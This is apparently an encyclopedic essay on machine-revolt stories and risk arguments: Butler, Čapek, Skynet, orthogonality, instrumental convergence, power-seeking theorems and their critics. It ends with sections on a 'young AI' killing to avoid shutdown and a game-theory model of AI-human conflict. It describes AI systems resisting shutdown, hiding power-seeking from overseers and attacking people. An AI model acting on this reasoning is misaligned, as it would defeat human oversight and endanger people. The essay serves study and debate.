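# Hostile machines: scenarios in which AI turns against humanity, and how they are classified

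## The story of the machine revolt and the questions to ask of it

Hostile machines, in fiction and in writing on risk, are artificial systems that kill, enslave, torment or displace people. Novelists and playwrights have told versions of the story since the nineteenth century, and around 1950 mathematicians began to discuss it as a practical possibility. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now take some versions seriously and reject others. Hostility here means action directed against people, whatever the motive, and the motives vary more among the famous stories than their reputation suggests.

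### From Butler to Warwick

The Royal Society's 2018 report on narratives about AI traces imaginative thinking about intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*. The idea that machines might replace humanity arose with Darwin's theory of evolution. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, signed "Cellarius". Butler proposed that machines form a new kingdom beside the animals and plants, and that they evolve through selection for their usefulness to people, as animals evolve through natural selection. He argued that people keep making machines more self-regulating and so will, over the ages, become "the inferior race".

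Butler gave these successors no evil passions, jealousy or avarice, and no motive to turn against anyone. He wrote that man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and that the machines will treat him kindly because they need him to build, feed and repair them. The only call to violence is against the machines. Butler ends the letter by demanding "war to the death" against every one of them, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. He developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which later writers cite more often than the letter.

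The Czech playwright Karel Čapek depicted an actual revolt in his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which appeared in 1920 and premiered in January 1921. The word "robot" comes from this play and derives from the Czech *robota*, meaning drudgery or servitude, according to an introduction to the play on a Seton Hill University site. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* reports that Čapek wrote it shortly after the First World War, whose mechanical and chemical weapons had appalled him.

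In the play, a factory on an island makes artificial workers, called robots, and sells them everywhere, to both armies and manufacturers. Human births stop. Then the robots organise and seize the firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships. In a manifesto, they declare man an enemy and a parasite and order robots everywhere to kill all mankind, preserve the factories and return to work. They kill everyone except Alquist, a builder. They cannot make more of themselves, because Helena, the wife of the factory's manager, has burned the only manuscript that explains how. At the end two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

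The label "grievance" only partly fits the robots' motive. When Helena asks Radius, a robot with an improved brain, whether he hates people, he answers that they are weaker and less skilful than robots and do nothing but give orders, and that he wants to be "master over people". He does not complain of cruelty. His replies show resentment of servitude, ambition and contempt, and in the manifesto the robots also pass judgment on mankind as a whole.

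Čapek also did not think his story of a robot revolt was about machines. In 1935 he read of a Moscow film in which steel robots trample the world, and he protested in a newspaper column, available in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996). His robots, he wrote, were made through chemistry as an alternative to living matter, and could in time acquire souls. He thought the idea that cogwheels might rebel either overvalued mechanics or insulted life. In his view, then, only something close to a person could have a grievance.

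Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, drew on Butler instead. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, people should expect the machines to take control, as Butler describes in *Erewhon*. Turing gave the machines no motive for this; they would take control because they could think better than people. According to Oxford University Press (2018), newspapers of the period made more lurid predictions, including that human beings would sink to "degenerate serfs" or die out as "victims of their own brain products", and that thinking machines would make many essential workers redundant.

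Norbert Wiener gave a different kind of warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He started from checkers programs that, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the people who had written them, using tactics nobody had foreseen. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so human criticism may arrive too late to help. When such a machine is given a carelessly stated purpose, the result is like the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns.

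Wiener's gravest example is a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. Its makers must train it on a war game, because fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. It would be doing what its makers told it to do, not rebelling against them. Wiener asked them to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He did allow for something closer to revolt when he compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

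Most people now picture the machine revolt as James Cameron filmed it in *The Terminator* (1984). Kyle Reese, a soldier from the year 2029, tells Sarah Connor how the war began. The American military had handed its defences to a computer network, Skynet, which became intelligent, classed all people as a threat, not just those on the other side, and started a nuclear war. Its machines then hunted the survivors and kept some alive in camps to load corpses. Close to defeat, Skynet sends a humanoid killing machine back to 1984 to murder Sarah before she can give birth to John Connor, the leader of the human resistance. Both films give self-defence as the motive, and the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), adds that Skynet's operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to switch it off. Skynet then fired at Russia, knowing that the counter-strike would kill its enemies at home.

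Thirteen years after the first film, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, offered a similar plot as a forecast. He published *March of the Machines* in March 1997 and summarized it in a newspaper article the same week. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) argued that people rule the earth because they are the most intelligent creatures on it, that machines will become more intelligent, and that people will therefore lose their place. He imagined a military network that fires before an enemy network can, and that nobody dares to switch off because doing so would leave their own side open to attack. He thought this would eventually lead to "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets.

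That argument is about succession, like Butler's, and it leaves open why the new rulers would treat people badly. According to *In the Mind of the Machine*, Andrew's (1999) review of the book's revised edition, Warwick's answer is that the threat comes from machines that acquire a goal of self-preservation, either because people build it in or because it evolves. Warwick also suggests that machines might hunt people for sport or stage gladiatorial combats, which self-preservation does not explain.

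### What Cave and Dihal found in the stories

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study portrayals of AI at the University of Cambridge, published the best-known classification of these fears in 2019. They based it on an analysis of portrayals of AI from the English-speaking West, and paired each hope with the fear it contains. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal explain the pairs in *Scary Robots*.

| Hope | Fear | How the one turns into the other |
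|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Inhumanity | In pursuit of a longer life a person becomes more machine than human |
| Ease | Obsolescence | Freedom from work becomes loss of work |
| Gratification | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance | Uprising | The power that people build for use against others turns on them |

In the same paper, Cave and colleagues tested the scheme on an online panel of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the United Kingdom, without telling them how the eight ideas were paired. Recognition followed the pairs much as the scheme predicts, with 55% having heard of obsolescence and 53% of ease, compared with 44% for uprising and 30% for dominance. Uprising worried 45% of respondents and excited 7%, and 30% thought it likely to come true. Obsolescence was better known and worried more people (51%), but its wording in the questionnaire overlapped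 with that of alienation, and Cave and colleagues admit this may have blurred the answers to both.

The survey used the statement that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us" to represent uprising. The statement doesn't mention an attack, so a respondent could agree with it while thinking of Butler's kindly masters, Turing's better thinkers or Skynet. The four fears sort stories by what people stand to lose. That suits a study of public feeling, but a reader who wants to know whether any of the stories could happen has to break them down differently.

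### Three questions

Three questions help in assessing a story of machine revolt: what the machine's goal is, what it can do, and what happens to people. The answers are largely independent, and a scenario is only as plausible as the least plausible of them.

To say that a machine wants something means that its behaviour steers towards some outcome and adjusts when obstacles appear, as a chess program steers towards checkmate. It need not imply that the machine has feelings. A final goal (also called a terminal goal) is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with another goal. If a woman takes a bus across town to visit a friend, the visit is her final goal and the bus ride is instrumental. If the friend comes to her instead, she no longer wants to take the bus.

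Misalignment is a difference between the goals that an AI system has and those that its makers intended. It differs from a breakdown: a satellite navigator that freezes is broken, but one that sends a lorry down a farm track because the track is the shortest route is working as built, even though its makers wanted something else. Misalignment also differs from hostility. Early in *R.U.R.*, before any revolt, robot soldiers kill more than seven hundred thousand civilians, evidently on the orders of their commander, and so do what the person in charge of them wants.

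These terms distinguish four possible motives. A machine can harm people out of indifference, because it gives their welfare no weight, positive or negative. It can harm them because they stand in the way of something it needs for another goal, which is a conflict over means. It can harm them out of spite, a final preference for frustrating what others want. Or it can reach a moral judgement that the world would be better without humanity, as the robots come close to doing in their manifesto.

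The plot of the Skynet story does little to settle which of these explanations is right. If Skynet hates people and their deaths are its final goal, then the nuclear war, the camps and the pursuit of the last survivors all follow. But every scene also fits if Skynet only wants to keep running and killing is an instrumental goal. On that reading, it struck first because its operators tried to shut it down, hunted the survivors because they took up arms, and went after their leader's mother because he was about to win. Wiener's reading fits too, in which the network is still carrying out an order to remove threats to the country but defines those threats too broadly.

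Self-defence and hatred would lead Skynet to act differently only in situations the films never show. If people gave up every means of switching it off, a Skynet acting in self-defence would no longer have a reason to kill them, but one that hated them would keep killing. The difference matters for preventing such a war, because a truce can work only if Skynet is acting in self-defence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has catalogued the routes to dangerous AI, ranks a self-aware rebellion as the least likely.

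What a machine can do depends partly on whether it is only a language model or an agent. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, so it can write answers to questions. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, checking the result of each before choosing the next. When asked for a cake recipe, a language model writes one, while an agent with a shopping account orders the ingredients and tries a second shop if the first has no flour. Many current agents consist of a language model and software that carries out the commands it writes.

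Storytellers tend to grant their machines whatever capability the revolt requires. Čapek's robots outnumber people by a thousand to one, and Skynet starts out in charge of the missiles. Warwick noticed this problem and conceded that an intelligent network with no means of physical action could take over banking and the stock exchange but not much else. Andrew objected that in most of the book Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate, so his definition assumes his conclusion. Andrew also argued for comparing a breakaway group of machines with human beings and all the machines that still serve them, rather than one machine with one brain. On that comparison, he found a takeover rather less likely.

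People meet different fates in these scenarios. They die out in *R.U.R.* and live on as livestock or pets in Warwick's forecast. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer keeps the last five people alive to torture them. Butler expects people to lose only their supremacy, and thinks they will probably be better off. A single scenario can include more than one of these fates. In *R.U.R.*, the birth rate has fallen to nothing before the robots publish their manifesto, and a scientist at the factory says this is because so many robots are at work that people have become superfluous.

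## Machines that harm people through indifference

Most researchers who write about the dangers of AI have dropped hatred from the story. They argue instead that a machine could destroy humanity while holding nothing against it, simply because people's welfare has no place among its goals. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine could have almost any final goal.
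2. Almost any final goal makes the same few means useful, including survival and resources.
3. People use resources, live on top of them and consist of them.
4. A sufficiently capable machine that gives people's welfare no weight will therefore harm them while pursuing something else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the first two premises and gave them their standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper is about superintelligence, a hypothetical agent whose reasoning far exceeds that of any human.

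### An intelligence that wants paperclips

Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The name refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't indicate its position on the other. He imagines machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser has become the standard test case for the argument.

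Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This answers an objection people often raise when they first hear the scenario, that a really intelligent being would see that paperclips aren't worth having. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who described a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan brilliantly without being able to grasp them.

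The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy, though he thinks a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human values. Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argued first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, and then that if people can build a human-level AI at all, they can build one with any goal. Neither philosopher shows which goals real training will produce, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

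Orthogonality also makes it risky to read human motives into machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to treat AI as a threat to human survival, illustrated the mistake in 2008 with the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. A creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would have no reason to desire her. The artist found her attractive, took this for a fact about her, and probably never considered how the monster would see her. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, quotes another passage in which Yudkowsky pictures a map of all possible minds, with human beings filling one tiny circle.

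Bostrom suggests that an AI could be less like a human than an alien would be. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and offspring, while an AI need not care about any of them. This weakens the assumption that a powerful machine will hate people, and equally the assumption that a very intelligent one will have the benevolence or humility people associate with wisdom.

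### From paperclips to people

Computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom kept the idea but found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Nearly everyone has a good instrumental reason to file a tax return, for example, but nobody has a drive to do it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

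The paperclip maximiser has a reason to stay switched on, even though it sets no value on its own existence, because switching it off would mean fewer paperclips. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of this argument, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The machine has the same reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to making staples. More intelligence, better factories and more steel would all raise output, so it has a reason to seek those too.

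Setting the machine a modest target may not help. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips and which always takes the action with the best expected result. It can never be certain that it has made 32 good ones, so it could use more resources to count them again, then to test the counting equipment, and so on indefinitely. This argument holds only if the extra checks have no downside for the machine and no better action is available. The result is different if delay counts against the goal. Gallow gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be a mistake for this machine because it would delay the milk.

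Bostrom covers the third premise in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." He argues that with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, and spacecraft that copy themselves would make even distant resources easy to obtain, so the machine would have little reason to stop at any particular amount. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, had already imagined a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Yudkowsky put the argument more briefly in his best-known sentence on the subject, writing that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

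The footnote gives two reasons a machine might harm people. Getting rid of them because they are threats is an attack, carried out as a means to an end. Using up their land, sunlight and atoms is closer to building a road over an ants' nest, because people's deaths would be a side effect. Whether the machine might find it worthwhile to spare them is a separate question.

Bostrom's pi-calculating machine turns on people only when it predicts that destroying them will yield more digits than cooperating with them. Until then it may behave very well, so good conduct by a weak machine is poor evidence of what it would do with more power. Bostrom also grants that expansion may not be worth the resources it takes if a machine lacks efficient technology or has rivals as strong as itself. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that one could begin to see the outlines of an argument that the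 "default outcome" of creating such a machine is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. Gallow notes that Bostrom never formulates this argument carefully in the book and hedges most of his claims.

### LeCun, Pinker and the urge to dominate

Several well-known scientists think the whole worry rests on the error Yudkowsky warned against. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. *The Selfish Machine* explains that, on this view, people might have to fear an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy, but not one they built themselves.

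The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case in his answer to the website Edge's 2015 question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* Stories of AI disaster, he wrote, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He grants that history includes the occasional despot or serial killer. But in a remark that introduces his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he attributes them to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes him as saying that AI might just as well develop "along female lines" and solve problems with no desire to annihilate innocents.

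Pinker's argument that a machine need have no survival instinct is a good answer to a film in which the network simply hates people, and to Warwick's assumption that the more intelligent species will rule. It does not answer Bostrom, who agrees that a machine need have no such instinct. Pinker also comes close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis when he says, in a passage reproduced in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". The two disagree about whether a machine must want control for its own sake in order to take it. The paperclip maximiser has no such desire, and would remove people because they were in its way, as a householder clears snow from a path.

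Pinker makes two other points that this reply does not answer. In a passage excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he writes that a system that pursued paperclips and ignored every other goal, including not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid", and that a technologically sophisticated society would never invent one and give it power. The first point is partly a dispute about the word "intelligence", since Pinker counts balancing many goals as part of it and Bostrom does not. The second is a prediction about engineers, and it is fair in that nobody plans to build a paperclip maximiser, but Bostrom worries that people will build something with an equally narrow goal by mistake.

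Pinker also expected engineers to have plenty of time to correct such mistakes, because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". That was a reasonable view when he wrote it in 2015, but progress is no longer slow.

### A theorem about staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) responds to this dispute with a formal version of the second premise. It cites LeCun, Zador and Pinker among those who suspect that the worry comes from treating machines as people, and tries to derive the worry without doing so. Its model is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, actions that take the agent from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible over time. Turner and colleagues hold the states and the effects of actions fixed, vary the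 rewards, and ask which actions are optimal for most of the possible rewards.

In a toy example, a machine can either accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose one of three other permanent outcomes. The rewards for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so the chance of a tie is zero and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore best in three cases out of four, even though nobody has given the machine a goal of surviving. If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

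The theorem does not depend on how the rewards are distributed. Any four different numbers, say 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the full set of reshuffled versions an orbit. When they write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit it holds at least as often as it fails. They prove that if an agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, and has other places to settle, then most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a state that it can never leave.

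Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of lasting situations. So for most ways of assigning rewards to those situations, it is best not to die immediately, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's actual score.

In the paper's title, "power" is a technical term. A state's power is roughly the average reward per step that an agent starting there can expect if it plays optimally, taken over many possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent must take the one reward available there. A state from which the agent can choose which of two states to stay in permanently has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws. Power in this sense means having options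 and does not require control over anyone.

The assumptions matter a good deal, and Turner and colleagues state most of them openly:

- The agent follows an optimal policy. Systems that learn are rarely optimal in complicated environments.
- The environment is finite, the agent can observe its full state, and the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.
- The shutdown result concerns the long run. An agent that cared only about its very next state would prefer shutdown half the time in the toy case, however many options lay beyond.
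- Every reshuffled reward function gets one vote. Turner and colleagues concede that some are likelier than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good one.

The theorem also does not model people. The claim that optimal agents will gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment" is a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power in their sense would disempower others. The result therefore supports part of the second premise, for an idealised agent, but neither supports nor weakens the third.

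### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that writers on AI risk shift between three claims of very different strength: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. A prediction of catastrophe depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about nation states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of foreigners.

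Both examples depend on that weight. Thorstad spares the bank because he cares about the people it would hurt, and the paperclip maximiser by definition does not. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that an indifferent and very capable machine would be dangerous. It does more to weaken the claim that such a machine is likely, because a small error in a machine's goals would not be enough. Thorstad points out that a machine that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To produce a dangerous machine, its makers would have to give people's survival far too little weight in its goals, or give something else so much weight that the loss of humanity hardly counted.

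Thorstad begins his criticism of the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state contains something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has seven states and there are only three other outcomes, the reasoning of the toy case favours Dreamland in seven cases out of ten. If counting states is a good guide to what agents do, engineers can therefore make machines safe by offering them Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat the seven states as much the same, but that means giving up the count as a guide to what agents do.

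A defender could answer that the differences between factories, computers and planets matter to many goals, unlike those between rooms full of imaginary sheep. That seems right, but it assumes something about what the goals are, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

Thorstad also doubts that the reshuffled reward functions describe agents that could easily have existed. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it does not follow that he is lucky not to be one. If the list also includes blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most reshuffled versions favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. He expects many of these criticisms to apply to later theorems that build on the same model, including one by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) on trained agents.

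Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, will have desires drawn at random, and asks what decision theory then predicts. He gives every possible world a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The numbers are drawn independently, with the same average for every world and a symmetric spread around it. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision.

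When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she can be more likely to choose some than others. In one of Gallow's examples the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%, and the likeliest choice is the act that leaves least to chance. The expected value of an act with many possible results is an average over all of them, so it tends to fall near the middle and is seldom the highest. Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. As in the toy case, Sia compares one fixed result with the best of several, and the best of several usually wins. The same mechanism favours keeping her present desires, because she can then choose the option they rank highest later.

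A bias towards having choices is still not a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Randomly drawn desires make her much likelier to play the first round than to take the safe option, because most of the possible plans begin by playing. Checked against Bostrom's list, his results look like this:

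| Means on Bostrom's list | Gallow's finding for desires drawn at random |
|---|---|
| Survival | No general bias; it depends on the decision Sia faces |
| Unchanged final goals | A bias in favour, in many decisions |
| More intelligence | No bias in favour; unpredictable results may count slightly against it |
| Better technology | No bias in favour, for the same reason |
| More resources | No bias in favour |

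He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, so they choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but any one person is unlikely to pick either.

Turner and colleagues contradict Gallow less sharply than the table suggests. Their result applies to maps on which shutdown closes off options, while the roulette game is a map on which the risk of death opens them. Real shutdown looks more like the first kind. The argument about acquiring resources is harder to defend. Gallow suggests that removing people might even leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions.

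Goal preservation, the one item on the list that passes Gallow's test, is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. More fundamentally, Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines whether the existing accounts can support a dangerous kind of convergence.

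*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is the most useful reply to the critics, though it concedes a good deal to them. It formalises the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal and finds at least some truth in it. But the claim may not predict much, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without substantive information about its final goals. Tarsney finds that the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This is the case Bostrom had in mind, but it means that the argument is weakest for the systems on which anyone could test it.

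### What training puts into the machine

Gallow and Turner both start by treating an AI's goals as random. But developers train a system for a particular task, so one might expect its goal to be that task or something close to it. Gallow calls this a fair concern and sets it aside, while Thorstad makes it a large part of his case.

Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong in two familiar ways. The first is that the reward can be a poor stand-in for what the designers want. A simulated agent that lost reward for each dry tomato it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. The second is that a system can learn the wrong goal from a sound reward. An agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But he argues that these were very simple systems, and that nothing like them has shown the degree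 of misalignment that a catastrophe would require.

Thorstad's main evidence that newer systems differ is their grasp of morality. Russell once imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad gave the same task to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

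A system that can give that answer, explaining why Russell's plan is monstrous, is unlikely to carry out the plan because it misunderstood the instruction. But under the orthogonality thesis, a machine could understand perfectly well what people value and still pursue something else, and it would be hard to tell from a conversation whether it cared about those values.

Training might also favour power-seeking without anybody intending it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that seeking power often leads to useful results, which then earn reward. Developers who punish power-seeking when they see it may teach the system to do it discreetly, or where nobody is watching. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which the language models that took the most power-seeking actions in a game were those fine-tuned to maximise its reward. If this is right, systems could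 converge on power-seeking without their goals being drawn at random, because training reinforces behaviour that earns reward.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers grow an AI system more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody chooses the goals it develops. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply none. They expect a superintelligence built by anything like present methods to have similarly strange goals, in which human welfare hardly figures, and to kill everyone in pursuing them.

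The comparison with evolution supports the claim that a machine's goals will differ from the intended ones better than it supports the claim that those goals will give no weight to people, because evolution also left most parents loving their children. Yudkowsky and Soares think the range of possible goals is so wide that such a kind result would be a fluke. This again raises the question of how far training narrows the range of possibilities on Yudkowsky's map.

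Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, and his colleagues are less certain of the outcome in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that current training methods could produce agents with goals that nobody specified, including self-preservation, and that people could irreversibly lose control. They propose building an intelligent system without agency, a "Scientist AI", that would explain observations and answer questions, with an estimate of its own uncertainty, but would not act to bring anything about. If such a system can be built, the second premise does not apply to it, because survival and resources are useful only to something with a goal. Gallow wonders in passing why a machine that plays chess or directs air traffic would need to want anything. It may not need to, but Bengio and his colleagues observe that the leading companies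 are increasingly working on systems that plan, act and pursue goals on their own.

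## Machines that attack people as a means to an end

A machine that gives people's welfare no weight may still have reasons to attack them deliberately. In instrumental hostility, the machine harms people on purpose, not as a side effect, because disabling or killing them helps it achieve some other goal.

A machine that attacks people as a means to an end gains nothing from the harm itself, unlike a spiteful machine. It will therefore prefer any easier or safer way of reaching its goal, and whether it attacks depends on its alternatives and on what it expects people to do to it. For this reason, writers on such attacks draw more on the study of war than on the psychology of hatred.

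### Why a weak machine might be quicker to kill

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that a machine may have most reason to kill early on, before it becomes superintelligent. They describe a "young AI" that is somewhat more capable than most people and has begun to improve itself. If it escapes from its owners, people may shut down the internet, cut off electricity worldwide or even use nuclear weapons to stop it. The owners probably still have its source code, so they can also run a second copy and set it to hunt the first.

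Other developers are also a threat to the first machine. Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about 100 teams are trying to build human-level AI, and that all will succeed within two years of one another, at even intervals. On those figures, a rival appears roughly every seven days. A week may be too short for the first machine to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority over all rivals to dominate the world completely. The figures are rough and reflect the industry of about 2017, but the argument depends only on the leading teams being close together.

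Killing everyone would prevent people from switching a machine off or building a rival. Since a young AI has little time and limited skill, Turchin and Denkenberger expect it to choose crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, making a fairly simple biological weapon or releasing a computer virus that takes over existing robots. A more advanced AI that could build its own nanomachines could probably take over the world without killing anyone. They also think a machine is less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers supposed, since it might benefit from keeping them alive. Even so, a machine that had ignored humanity for years might sterilise the Earth if people tried to build a competitor.

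Turchin and Denkenberger expect a young AI to behave in almost the same way whether its final goal is to make paperclips, maximise smiles or be truly benevolent, because it cannot pursue any of these goals until it is secure. A benevolent AI would use gentler methods only if they did not endanger its eventual success.

But a young AI also has strong reasons not to kill everyone. It depends on people for chips and electricity, and Turchin and Denkenberger think it may need human workers, perhaps as slaves, until it has the technology to do without them. Extermination would make sense only once the AI could manage without people but could not yet easily control them, and there may never be such a period. They also point out that an AI that works with its owners has an advantage over a runaway, because it doesn't have to use resources to hide or fight. It would therefore do better to cooperate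 until it was strong enough to be sure of winning, unless it expected its owners to replace it soon.

### The advantage of striking first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that owners would usually want to replace an AI system whose goals differ from their own. They start from the fact that the law treats an AI system as its owner's property. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to the company than one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company has good reason to shut down or retrain the first. Shutdown or retraining would keep the system from its goal, so it has reason to resist. If it did, the police and the government would take the company's side. The company would get the benefit of a shutdown, but everyone who might help the company would bear the risk of retaliation.

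They turn this into a game between a machine and humanity, each treated as a single player. The machine is moderately powerful, meaning that people cannot reliably control it and it cannot reliably overpower them. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutdown and retraining count as attacks by people, and anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals counts as an attack by the machine. Both sides attack with full force, because an enemy that survives may strike back. The payoffs are as follows:

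| | People attack | People leave the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine attacks** | 1,000 each | Machine 5,000, people 0 |
| **Machine leaves people alone** | Machine 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever people do, the machine does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the machine does not deter it, because it already expects people to destroy it.

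Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it depends on assumptions about war. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains a great deal, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. They acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. If each side instead preferred peace as long as the other kept it, the danger would come only from mistrust.

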